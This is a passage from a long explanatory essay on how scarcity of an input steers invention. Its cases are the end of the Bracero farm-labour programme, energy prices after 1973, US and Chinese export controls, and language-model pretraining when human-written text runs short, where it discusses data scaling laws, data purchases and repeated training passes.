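A century later, the United States government deliberately created a shortage of farm workers. Starting in 1942, agreements with Mexico known as the Bracero programme allowed Mexican workers to take temporary jobs on American farms. About 335,000 came each year in the 1950s. The government ended the programme in December 1964 to improve wages and employment for American farm workers, reasoning that farmers with fewer workers to choose from would have to pay more.

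Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested this by comparing states that had relied heavily on Bracero workers with states that had not. They detected no effect on farm wages or employment. Noisy data alone can produce such a result, but they could also reject the wage rise that standard theory predicts when technology does not respond. They attribute this to farmers adopting methods that needed less labour and changing which crops they grew.

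Either change can keep wages flat. Suppose a valley with 500 pickers loses 100. If its growers buy harvesting machines that do the work of 100 pickers, or replace enough of their vegetables with wheat, they need only 400 pickers and have no reason to bid up wages. Neither change requires a new invention if the machines are already on sale.

Two older studies, summarised in the Working Immigrants blog post *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017), suggest that the outcome depended heavily on the crop. J. D. Mason found that Michigan farmers planted fewer pickling cucumbers in 1965 and 1966, then expanded again in 1967 as they made more use of a mechanical harvester. Growers of winter melons seem to have had no comparable machine. Wise estimated that the end of the programme reduced their production by 23% and raised wages by 67%. This doesn't contradict the statewide results,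 because a wage rise in one small crop would hardly affect a state's average.

San (2023), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, looked for new inventions instead. He searched the text of American patents from 1948 to 1985 for the names of 16 crops and found 2,563 patents for harvesting and mowing. He compared crops by how much they had depended on foreign seasonal workers, who were nearly all Mexican. According to San's 2021 manuscript, these workers did 55% of the seasonal work on lettuce in 1964 but only 2% on tobacco. After the programme ended, patents for the more dependent crops rose sharply relative to the others and stayed high for more than 15 years.

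The crops with the most Bracero workers may simply have been those that nobody had mechanised yet, in which case inventors would have turned to them anyway. San checked this in two ways and found similar results each time. First, he predicted each crop's dependence on Bracero workers from its distance to Mexico and the size of the historical Mexican population in the counties that grew it, neither of which should depend on how easy the crop is to harvest by machine. Second, he controlled for how much technologically related crops had relied on foreign workers. These checks make the alternative explanation less convincing, though 16 crops is still a small sample.

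San also found that patents increased more for the tasks that required the most labour. He assumes that inventions for these tasks, such as the tomato harvester, mostly replace workers, whereas a new fertiliser raises output from the same land and labour. On that assumption, his result supports Acemoglu's theorem that scarcity encourages technology that lowers the marginal product of the scarce input.

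### Adoption and invention

The two Bracero studies are compatible because they measure different responses. Clemens and colleagues looked at what farmers did with the machines and crops available to them, while San looked at what inventors produced. San suggests that the new inventions help explain why wages did not rise. That could be true of later years, but it is less convincing for the first few harvests, because an inventor who applied for a patent in 1965 could hardly have had machines on many farms by that summer. The immediate response is better explained by farmers adopting existing machines and changing crops, and invention could have added to these changes later.

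San dates patents by when the inventor applied and reports new technologies right after the Bracero programme ended, so some of the work had probably started earlier. Opposition to the programme had been growing since the early 1960s, and in March 1962 the government required farmers to pay Bracero workers at least the average wage in their state. Inventors may have been responding to a shortage they expected.

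Even with both responses, farm owners did not recover their losses. Within participating states, farm values fell further in the counties that had depended most on the programme. San concludes that losing the workers harmed owners in the medium and long run despite the new technology. The adjustment appears to have reduced owners' profits even though wages stayed flat, so flat wages alone don't show that farms adjusted at little cost.

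How long people expect a shortage to last may affect how much they invent. Farmers and inventors had good reason to think the Bracero programme had ended for good, and patents stayed high for more than 15 years. The blockade ended with the war, but many people in Britain doubted that the South could grow as much cotton without slavery. In August 1862 *The Economist* warned that Southern production might be smaller and costlier for some time, perhaps for ever. Patents for Indian cotton machinery fell back within about two years of the peace. An inventor certain the blockade would last only four years would have had much less reason to start on a new gin in 1863.

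Both cases were sudden shocks, but the best-known evidence from farming covers 80 years. Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan argued in 1970 that American farmers, who had plenty of land but few workers, came to rely on machinery, while Japanese farmers, who had little land, relied on fertiliser and better seeds. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode objected in 1993 that the history of prices and farming methods within the United States did not fit this account well.

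## Energy prices and energy-saving inventions since the 1970s

The Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 started a rise in energy prices that lasted until 1981. Economists studying this shortage have detailed records of what followed, in patents, shop catalogues and national accounts. Fossil fuel prices fell back during the 1980s, but in 1993, relative to what manufacturers paid for labour and materials, electricity still cost American households 24% more than in 1973, and gas cost 69% more.

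### Energy patents and the ideas behind them

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to measure how strongly inventors respond to energy prices. He estimated an elasticity of 0.354, which means that once inventors have had time to respond, a 10% rise in energy prices increases energy technologies' share of all patents by about 3.5%, and a doubling increases it by about 28%.

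Popp's 1999 draft describes an earlier version of the data, covering 22 groups of technologies. Half supply energy (such as solar power) and half save it (such as methods of reusing industrial waste heat). He left out patents by foreign inventors and government agencies, and dated each patent by its year of application. He used shares of all patents rather than counts because the total varied widely for unrelated reasons, falling from about 55,000 applications in 1971 to 32,000 in 1985 and recovering to 59,000 by 1990.

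In most of the groups, patenting jumped during the energy crises but peaked in the late 1970s, while prices were still rising. A loss of political support probably did not cause the decline, which began under President Carter, when support for energy research was at its highest. Popp suspected that inventors were using up the best ideas.

He tested this with citations. A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so if inventors keep citing solar patents from 1975, those patents presumably gave them something useful. Popp modelled the probability p that a patent cites another one t years older in the same field:

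p = α × exp(−β₁t) × (1 − exp(−β₂t))

Here β₁ is the rate at which knowledge goes out of date and β₂ is the rate at which it spreads. The factor α covers everything else. Popp separated out differences between fields and changes in citing habits, which left a measure of how useful each year's patents were to later inventors.

In most fields this measure fell over time, so inventors had less to build on. Fuel cells and the continuous casting of steel were exceptions, with peaks around 1980. In the draft, changes in the usefulness of existing knowledge affected energy patenting about twice as much in an average year as price changes did. The published article uses different estimates but also finds strongly significant effects for both. Popp expected the burst of patents after a price rise to be short, because researchers leave a field as its returns decline.

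Some of the early patents also fail the timing test. Popp suggests that inventors took part of the first wave "off the shelf", particularly in energy supply, where they already knew how to build devices that were unprofitable while energy was cheap. Improvements to established technologies usually required new research. British inventors also drew on existing knowledge at the start of the cotton blockade.

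The response also occurred outside the United States. Ley, Stucki and Woerter studied 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, over 30 years. They found that when energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher on average, industries produced 3.4% more green patents. The effect was larger at longer lags, so part of the response takes years to build up.

### Air conditioners and water heaters

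Many patents never become products, so Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999) studied products on sale in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*. They collected data from the catalogues of the American retailer Sears and from other public sources on 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters, dating from 1958 to 1993.

For each type of appliance they estimated how the cost of making a model, k, depended on its energy use, f, and its capacity, c:

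ln k = a + b₁ ln f + b₂ ln c

The number b₁ is negative because a model that uses less energy costs more to make. All models become cheaper to make if a falls over time, while saving energy in particular becomes cheaper if b₁ moves towards zero. Manufacturers can also adopt existing technology more widely, without inventing anything, by offering more of the efficient models they already know how to make.

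Energy prices had no detectable effect on the overall pace of product improvement, but they changed which models went on sale and made energy saving cheaper in air conditioners, though not in water heaters. Between 1960 and 1980, the average room air conditioner became much cheaper but only slightly more efficient. Over the next ten years, its efficiency rose substantially while its price fell only slightly. Manufacturers seem to have kept improving their products at a similar rate but shifted from lowering prices to raising efficiency.

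Newell and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level. The table gives the results for 1973–93, or 1973–88 for central air conditioners. The shares don't add up to 100% because the model is not linear.

| | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in energy efficiency | 29.7% | 58.9% | 11.2% |
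| Share due to energy prices | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| Share due to government efficiency standards | 24% | not estimated | 68% |
| Share due to neither | 43% | 62% | −10% |

Prices account for a quarter to a half of the gain. This share probably overstates how much invention contributed, because it includes gains from efficient models that manufacturers could already have made in 1973. The estimate for room air conditioners is also too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Much of the improvement in air conditioners would have come anyway, though Newell and colleagues note that some of it may have had causes they could not measure, such as government-funded research.

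Water heaters improved least, although gas prices rose far more than electricity prices. This is probably because they were more expensive to make efficient. In 1975, cutting energy use by 10% added about 4% to the cost of a room air conditioner, 12% to that of a central one, and 40% to that of a gas water heater.

Buyers also have to notice the price of energy. For room air conditioners and water heaters, Newell and colleagues found a clear response to prices only after the government required labels showing each model's efficiency. But makers of central air conditioners responded strongly without labels. The researchers speculate that buyers compare running costs more carefully when the purchase is large.

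The delays were moderate. Redesigning a single model took about one and a half to two years, and a typical cycle for introducing new models could last three years or more. Room air conditioners were still responding to a change in electricity prices five years later.

### Energy-saving technology in the whole economy

A forecaster cares more about whether the economy kept growing than about air conditioners. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) looked for energy-saving technology in aggregate American data. Their 2019 working paper describes the method in detail.

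In their model, firms produce output q from fossil energy e and a combination of capital and labour. The technology for using energy has a level A_e, and the technology for using capital and labour has a level A. Nobody can observe either level directly, but if firms pay for energy what it adds to output, energy's share of output, s, must satisfy

s = γ × (A_e × e / q)^((σ−1)/σ)

where γ is a constant and σ is the elasticity of substitution between energy and the capital-labour combination while technology stays fixed. Rearranging gives energy-saving technology in terms of quantities that statisticians do record:

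A_e = (q / e) × (s / γ)^(σ/(σ−1))

Hassler and colleagues set σ at just 0.02 because energy's share of output closely followed the price of energy, which means that firms barely reduced their energy use when energy first became expensive. At this value the last exponent is about −0.02, so tripling energy's share changes their measure of energy-saving technology by only about 2%. The measure is therefore almost the same as output per unit of fossil energy.

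Energy-saving technology improved by 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.54% a year from 1973 to 2009. At the later rate, a unit of energy supports about two and a half times as much output after 36 years. This shift towards saving the scarce input agrees with the theory of directed technical change for an elasticity of substitution (σ) this low, whereas research during the cotton famine turned towards the abundant fibre.

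The timing of the change makes it hard to dismiss as a coincidence, but switching from oil to nuclear power or from manufacturing to services also raises output per unit of fossil energy. Hassler and colleagues checked the effect of the shift to services by looking at manufacturing alone, where they found a similar but somewhat less pronounced change after 1973. They also point out that the growth of services may have been a response to expensive oil. Their single trend line after 1973 covers many years of falling energy prices, so it isn't enough to establish that high prices caused all of the improvement, though firms may have kept using and improving what they had learned during the crises.

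### Displacement of other research

Technology for using capital and labour grew by an average of 1.28% a year over the whole period, but it grew more slowly when energy prices were high. Hassler and colleagues interpret this as research shifting from saving capital and labour to saving energy. Their model cannot test that interpretation, because it holds the total amount of research fixed and so assumes that more research of one kind means less of the other. Recessions could also explain the slowdown. When factories stand partly idle, the same capital produces less, so measured technology grows more slowly even if research has not shifted.

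The model at least gives a sense of how large the displacement might have been. In its long run, energy takes about 7% of output and everything else takes 93%, so giving up one percentage point of growth in A yields about 13 points of growth in A_e, the ratio of the two shares. If that ratio also held after 1973, the acceleration in energy saving of about 2.4 points a year would have reduced growth in A by less than 0.2 points. American productivity growth slowed by considerably more than that in the 1970s, so displaced research could explain only a small part of the slowdown.

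Economists' predictions about induced innovation depend heavily on whether research on a scarce input displaces other research. Popp and Newell's column *Where does energy R&D come from?* compares two climate models. William Nordhaus assumed in 2002 that the supply of researchers is fixed, and found that induced innovation did little for welfare or climate policy. Buonanno and colleagues assumed in 2003 that energy research and other research support each other, and found a stronger effect.

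Popp and Newell (working paper 2009, journal article 2012) tested the assumption in *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?* by matching firms' patents to their financial data. When alternative-energy firms produced more alternative-energy patents, they produced fewer patents of other kinds, but car makers showed no such effect. The loss from this displacement may have been small, since later inventors cited the alternative-energy patents more often, and from a wider range of fields, than the same firms' other patents. Citations are an imperfect measure of value, but there is no sign in them that firms were sacrificing their best work.

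Two other sources differ on displacement. In the study by Ley and colleagues, a 10% rise in energy prices increased green patents by 3.4% and the ratio of green to other patents by 4.8%. If the two estimates are comparable, other patents fell by about 1%. *Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, examined large American government programmes, including one that spent about $50 billion on energy research between 1975 and 1982 (in 2002 dollars). It found "weak or nonexistent" evidence of displacement, and private research was higher during these programmes. This is weaker evidence against displacement than it seems, because governments may start large programmes when research budgets are growing anyway. Displacement seems to have occurred in some firms but to have been only partial across the economy.

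### Growth after the oil shocks

Hassler and colleagues are optimistic about the long run. In their model, energy's share of output would approach 100% as fossil fuels ran down if there were no research into saving energy. With that research, the share settles at about 7% and consumption grows by about 1.9% a year, only somewhat more slowly than in the past.

This projection assumes that researchers can keep trading one kind of progress for the other on similar terms. Popp's citation data suggest that the terms got worse within a decade, at least in the fields he studied. But output per unit of energy kept growing for more than 30 years after patenting peaked, which is a reason not to be too pessimistic. Adoption of earlier inventions and changes in what the economy produced may have sustained that growth after invention slowed.

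Productivity growth slowed after 1973. The oil shocks may have caused only part of the slowdown, but energy-saving research did not prevent it, partly because energy efficiency improves slowly. Suppose a country permanently loses 10% of its energy. With σ close to zero, output falls by nearly 10%, and energy efficiency has to rise by about 11% to restore it. At 2.54% a year, that takes a little over four years, during which the country has no net growth.

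The response is slow partly because firms keep their machines for a long time. *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change* (Casey, 2017) uses a putty-clay model, in which a firm can choose a machine's energy needs when installing it but cannot change them afterwards. A better design therefore saves energy only as firms replace their old equipment.

The energy case therefore gives good support to the claim that scarcity redirects research. The inventions worked, although prices explain less than half of the efficiency gains in the appliances that Newell and colleagues studied. New patents appeared during the crisis years and better appliances appeared within about five years of a price change, but the economy took decades to double its output per unit of energy. A forecaster in 1973 who counted on induced innovation would have correctly expected more efficient machines, but would still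 have been wrong to assume that the growth rate of the previous 20 years would continue through the next decade.

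## Trade restrictions that cut firms off from an input

The oil shocks raised costs for every firm at once, so economists could only estimate what inventors would have done without them. An export control allows a closer comparison, because a foreign government restricts certain products on a known date, and the firms that import them lose access while firms that import similar products don't. The importers choose neither the products nor the date, so their research plans can't have caused the shortage. The comparison is still imperfect because governments pick products for their military importance, and research on such products may be growing quickly anyway.

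When a trade restriction makes an input scarce, the scarcity may show only as a shadow price, the most a firm would pay for one more unit. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, but older restrictions have left a longer record.

### Chinese importers after 2007

In July 2006 the US Department of Commerce proposed to restrict exports to China of 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses. After a review it dropped 18 of them, and in June 2007 it imposed controls on the other 59, including jet engines, computer-controlled lathes, lasers and optical fibres. Under this "China Military Catch-All Rule", American exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a product was for military use. Many exporters could not work out a customer's links to the Chinese military, so they avoided any sale that might get them into legal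 trouble.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed about 10,000 Chinese firms from 2000 to 2013. It compared firms that had imported a controlled product before 2007 with those that had imported only products in the 18 dropped categories. Imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5% in value. Imports from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so firms did not make up the loss by buying from other countries.

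The importers also did more research. The table shows the change relative to the comparison firms and the results of two checks. The first pairs each importer with a comparison firm of similar size, growth and research record. The second reweights the comparison firms so that their earlier trends match the importers', which requires a much smaller sample.

| | Change | Significant with paired firms | Significant with reweighted firms |
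|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | +49.1% | no | yes |
| All patent applications | +41.3% | yes | no |
| Applications related to controlled products | +65.1% | yes | weakly |
| Other applications | +41.6% | yes | no |
| Active inventors | +30.4% | yes | weakly |

The evidence is firmest for patents related to the controlled products, as induced innovation predicts. But the percentages start from a low base. In an average year before 2007, only 2% of the firms applied for a related patent, and the rule raised that share by 1.1 percentage points. It raised the share applying for other patents by 2.9 points, from 12%, so most of the new activity was outside the controlled fields. Liu and colleagues interpret this as firms adapting in several ways at once. The R&D figure is a poor guide to how much more firms spent, because the statistical method counts a rise from zero to a small amount as a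 large change.

The timing fits the hypothesis. Importers and comparison firms showed no difference in research trends before 2007. The share of importers reporting any R&D rose sharply in the first two years, and their patenting was still higher in 2013.

The increase in patenting came from private firms, but the data include only 972 firm-years for state-owned firms, against about 70,000 for private firms, which is too few to tell whether state-owned firms responded differently. Firms that had patented before 2007 increased their patenting more than those that had not, perhaps because a firm has to learn how to patent.

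The effect on business was small and negative. Sales fell by 3.4% relative to the comparison firms, though that estimate is only weakly significant, and capital fell by 5.7%. Profits and employment showed no clear change. The losses may have been small even without good substitutes, because many of the controlled products were machine tools and instruments, which last for years. A factory that can't buy a new American lathe can keep using its old one. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the research eventually raised productivity.

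### The suppliers' response

Chinese firms that made the controlled products themselves responded in a more focused way, with more related patents but no significant increase in other patents. The share of these suppliers applying for a related patent in a given year rose by 4.4 percentage points from a base of about 2%. The number of related patents more than quadrupled, but the increase was only about 0.07 patents per supplier per year.

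The market-size effect from the theory of directed technical change may explain this better than the price effect. When American lathes disappear from the Chinese market, a Chinese lathe maker gains customers, much as it would from a tariff on imports. Liu and colleagues mention a precedent from the Napoleonic Wars, when a blockade cut France off from British trade and French firms adopted mechanised cotton spinning. Britain already had mechanised spinning, so the technology was new only to France. Chinese suppliers may likewise have developed new designs for machines that American firms already made. That would help China but do much less to advance technology worldwide.

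The suppliers' response may look larger than it was because Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from tax invoices that begin in 2014, seven years after the rule. Firms that tried to replace an American product and failed may have stopped selling by then, and some firms may have become suppliers because of their inventions.

### Rare-earth users after 2010

Three years later, China imposed its own restriction, on exports of rare earths, 17 metals with similar chemistry that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, catalysts, lasers and many other products. China mined 98% of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, and in September reports spread that it had stopped all shipments to Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. Prices rose 10- to 45-fold, depending on the metal, so this time the scarcity showed in market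 prices. China removed the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) scored each manufacturing industry by how much it needed rare earths and how hard they were to replace using 2008 technology. They used a language model to identify patents for using rare earths more efficiently or doing without them. Outside China, industries one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage had 7.4% more of these patents after 2010. Chinese industries, which still had plentiful supplies, showed no clear increase.

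Growing demand for electric cars and wind turbines could also have produced such patents, since both use rare-earth magnets. Alfaro and colleagues control for each industry's total patenting, and they note that the surge disappeared after 2015, when the restrictions ended but demand for green technology continued. Some inventors also stated their reasons. About a year after prices peaked, the Korean firm Daesung Electric applied for a patent on a position sensor without rare-earth magnets and cited the recent rise in rare-earth prices in its application.

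Other substitutes existed before the shortage. Lithium-ion batteries could replace a type of battery that contains rare earths. Ferrite magnets could replace rare-earth magnets in electric cars, but the motor would be about 30% heavier. New supply was slow to arrive. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened, closed again when its owner went bankrupt, and resumed production only in 2018.

The evidence that the inventions were useful is better here than in the Chinese case. Outside China, industries one standard deviation more exposed had export growth 0.35 percentage points a year higher, or about 3% over eight years. Productivity also grew faster in the more exposed industries. These results compare industries with one another, so they don't show that any industry was better off than it would have been without the restrictions.

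Using a model of world trade, Alfaro and colleagues estimate that the restrictions reduced output outside China by 0.013–0.029%, and that innovation offset roughly two-thirds of the loss that would have occurred if technology had been unable to change. They also argue that innovation can fully reverse the rise in costs for some heavy users. The loss is tiny with or without innovation because rare earths make up such a small share of costs. A shortage of an input that takes up a large part of a firm's budget would be much harder to absorb.

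The model is also weaker support for directed technical change than it first appears, because Alfaro and colleagues estimated its elasticities of substitution by assuming the theory and inferring the values from patents and prices. The estimates range from 0.77 for transport equipment to 1.39 for textiles. They are below 1 in eight of twelve industries, as the theory requires for research to shift towards saving the scarce input, but this agreement is partly a result of assuming the theory.

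Users of rare earths remained dependent on China, which still processes about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, China responded to new American tariffs by restricting exports of six rare-earth metals and of rare-earth magnets.

### Chinese firms on the Entity List

A third restriction had the opposite effect on patents. The US Department of Commerce keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that can receive certain American goods and technology only under licence. The list included 3 Chinese firms in 1997 and 345 in 2022. The World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that joined the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sectors that had similar patent histories.

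Listed firms' patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when Cao and colleagues gave more weight to patents that were often cited later, so the firms' patents had declined in quality as well as number. Unlisted firms in the same fields as important listed firms also patented less.

The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Listed firms without such partners patented more than before, mainly because they applied for patents in more years. The decline was also smaller among firms that already had the most patents.

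### Why the results differ

The best explanation is that the firms lost different things. The 2007 rule cut importers off from particular products but left them free to work with American engineers on everything else. Listing affects a firm's dealings with American suppliers in general, and it can also deter research partners and foreign customers. After the telecoms company Huawei was listed in 2019, it lost Google's services for its phones and, as the restrictions reached its chip-design arm, access to the most advanced chipmakers. Losing a machine gives a firm a reason to invent a substitute, but the firm is less able to do so if it has also lost its research partners.

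Cao and colleagues' results for American co-inventors and for whole fields of technology both support this. Chinese patenting rose in fields that supply ideas to the sanctioned fields and fell in fields that depend on the sanctioned ones. The rise resembles the response of the Chinese suppliers after 2007. But firms with American partners probably also sold more abroad, so losing foreign markets may explain part of their decline.

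Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, studied patents that applicants filed across borders from 2015 to 2020. They found that tensions between the US and China had no significant overall effect on knowledge flows between the two countries, but that flows fell sharply in a few fields, particularly those that rely on basic science. This is consistent with heavy losses for a few hundred listed firms. Yang and colleagues also found larger falls where China was close behind the United States, whereas Cao and colleagues found that firms in such sectors suffered less. Both findings can be true if American policy targets the fields where China is catching up and the firms in those fields are better able to cope.

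Differences in measurement explain less of the disagreement between the two studies. Liu and colleagues counted utility models, a type of patent with looser requirements, while Cao and colleagues left them out. But Liu and colleagues still found an increase when they counted only invention patents that the Chinese patent office later granted.

Subsidies could have raised patenting after 2007. The Chinese study's comparison removes the effect of policies that treated all firms in a county alike, but not the effect of state support aimed at makers and users of the controlled products. Liu and colleagues cite Dzhamilya Nigmatulina's finding that sanctioned Russian firms did well after 2014 because their government subsidised them. If China did the same, the shortage still led to research, but through a political decision that a forecaster can't predict from prices. Subsidies do less to explain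 why the two Chinese results differ, since firms on the Entity List were presumably at least as likely to receive them.

The studies also cover different periods. Most of the listings came in 2018 or later, so Cao and colleagues could observe many firms for only a few years, and they caution that longer-term effects may not have appeared yet. The short period alone probably does not explain the fall, because importers in the earlier case were doing more research within two years. Among listed firms, the decline in high-technology patents grew and became statistically significant two years after listing. Relations between the two countries had also worsened by then, which may have made lost partners harder to replace.

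### What patent counts leave out

Patent counts measure claimed inventions, not whether those inventions work well enough to replace the input a firm has lost. A Chinese firm's patent on a new lathe adds to the count even if the lathe cuts less accurately than the American one, costs twice as much, or never goes into production.

Researchers can partly account for patents that copy foreign inventions or add little to them. Since 2008, Chinese law has treated technology that is public anywhere in the world as prior art, so the patent office should reject simple copies of foreign inventions. Because granted patents increased, copying is a less likely explanation of the results for 2007, though a granted patent can still cover a trivial improvement. Researchers can also use citations, but these take years to accumulate, and inventors and examiners tend to favour patents from their own country.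 Cao and colleagues reduce both problems by counting citations over three years and comparing each patent with others from the same year, field and patent office.

Patent counts also change for reasons other than invention. A firm that loses its foreign customers has less reason to pay for patents abroad, even if it invents as much as before. Listed firms' international filings fell by about 16%, more than their total filings did, and lost markets may explain some of the difference. Counts would also understate invention if firms working on military technology keep their inventions secret, or overstate it if subsidies reward patenting.

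Output and productivity are better tests of whether a substitute works, and of these studies, only the one on rare earths found gains in them.

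## Training text for language models

Patents leave open whether a substitute works, but researchers can test a substitute for training text directly, by training one model with it and another without. The need for a substitute comes from pretraining, where a model's task is to predict the next token of its training text. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about 0.8 English words. Researchers score the model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In 2022 a team at DeepMind, working with a model called Chinchilla, found that the loss follows a simple formula:

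L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. A bigger model reduces the second term but not the third, so enlarging a model without adding more text brings smaller and smaller gains.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and a given amount of compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. The ideal amount of text therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a developer with four times the compute needs twice the text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) write in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that pretraining compute grows 4-fold a year and text on the web only 3%.

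### Forecasts of when text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated when the largest training sets would match the whole stock of public human-written text in size. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), the original forecast was that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The 2024 revision gave a range of 2026 to 2032, with a median of 2028.

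The revised estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. That implies about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10–40% of it is good enough for training, but developers can use that part several times. These adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets in 2024 held 10–15 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, a rate at which they would reach the limit in about four years. They would reach it a year earlier if developers trained their models on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, which makes a model of a given quality smaller and cheaper to run.

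The original forecast was too early. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, roughly four times the estimated number for Google's PaLM 2 a year before. The revised forecast incorporated findings from 2023 that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated collections and that models can learn from the same text more than once. The expected date of the shortage moved later partly because reusing text worked as a substitute for finding more.

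As of October 2026, the revised range has only just begun, and few leading developers publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how close the limit is. Epoch AI, where Villalobos and colleagues did this work, later examined possible limits on compute, power and data up to 2030 and judged that developers could probably overcome each of them.

New sources of text would not help for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social platforms and messaging apps could bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens. This would postpone the shortage by only a year and a half, and using private messages would gravely violate privacy. Paying people to write is even less promising, since ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

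### What developers pay for data

Developers copy most web text for free, so no market price reflects its scarcity, though some owners have begun to charge. In early 2024 Reddit agreed to license its users' posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year, and that May the publisher News Corp signed a deal with OpenAI reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The payments also cover fresh material and protection from lawsuits, so they are a poor measure of what an extra token is worth for training.

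Anthropic's settlement with authors in September 2025 is an even poorer one. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, because it had downloaded pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, and Anthropic had also bought and scanned printed books for far less. The settlement also covered little text. At 100,000 words a book, the total is about 60 billion tokens, or 0.4% of Llama 3's training set.

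Spending on specialised data is more informative. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes shortages of data quantity, quality (examples that show a familiar skill at a higher standard) and coverage (examples of skills that the existing data lacks). OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Mercor, a marketplace for such experts, reportedly had revenue of about $2 billion a year by mid-2026, and its competitor Surge AI about $1 billion. Forethought warns that these revenues overstate what leading developers spend on expert work, since they include the platforms' margins, less skilled work and sales to other customers.

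Developers also buy reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on them within a year.

These payments suggest that training text is lacking in quality and coverage more than in quantity. Nobody could fill a general training set at such prices. A banker typing 40 words a minute without stopping would cost about 6 cents a word, so a trillion words would cost over $60 billion.

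### Reading the same text again

The cheapest substitute for new text is to train on the old text again. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted a formula for D′, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

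D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R / R*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant of about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 times as much text as one pass, 16 passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repetition more directly, in smaller models. A second pass over the same text was worth 87–102% as much as fresh text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

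They also found that repetition can do harm, which the older formula rules out. In about a quarter of the cases they could compare, a model that read its text repeatedly ended with a higher loss than one that read the same text once. On a fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This is a problem for developers because their models keep growing while the stock of text barely grows.

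Some of the harm probably came from the training settings, which Chai and Xiong kept the same for every model size. Kim and colleagues (2025) allowed themselves only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute. Their models also got worse with too many passes or parameters until they raised weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. The best value was 30 times the usual one for the largest models. With it, the loss kept falling as models grew:

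L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. Even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43. Kim and colleagues got below it by ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Separately trained models seem to pick up different patterns in the same text. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the lowest loss they predict for larger and larger ensembles of larger and larger models.

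Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but a single model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the gain. Ensembling did even better on mathematical text, where an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a model trained in the usual way on 73 billion. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed.

Later work supports the main findings. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also found that the best weight decay was much higher than usual, across 20 combinations of model size and text. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), Baron, Berman and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens. With an earlier method, the loss fell to 3.35 at 10^19 operations and then rose. With better settings and ensembling, it kept falling and was below 3.20 at 10^20 operations, a 14% reduction in perplexity (roughly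 the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step).

Compute can therefore replace some of the missing text, but each further reduction in loss takes more compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes the limit as a separate data-bound regime, in which more compute no longer makes up for the lack of text. The experiments by Kim and colleagues were also tiny. Llama 3 trained on 75,000 times as much text as their models did, and only their extrapolation suggests that the saving would persist at larger scales.

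### Text written by models

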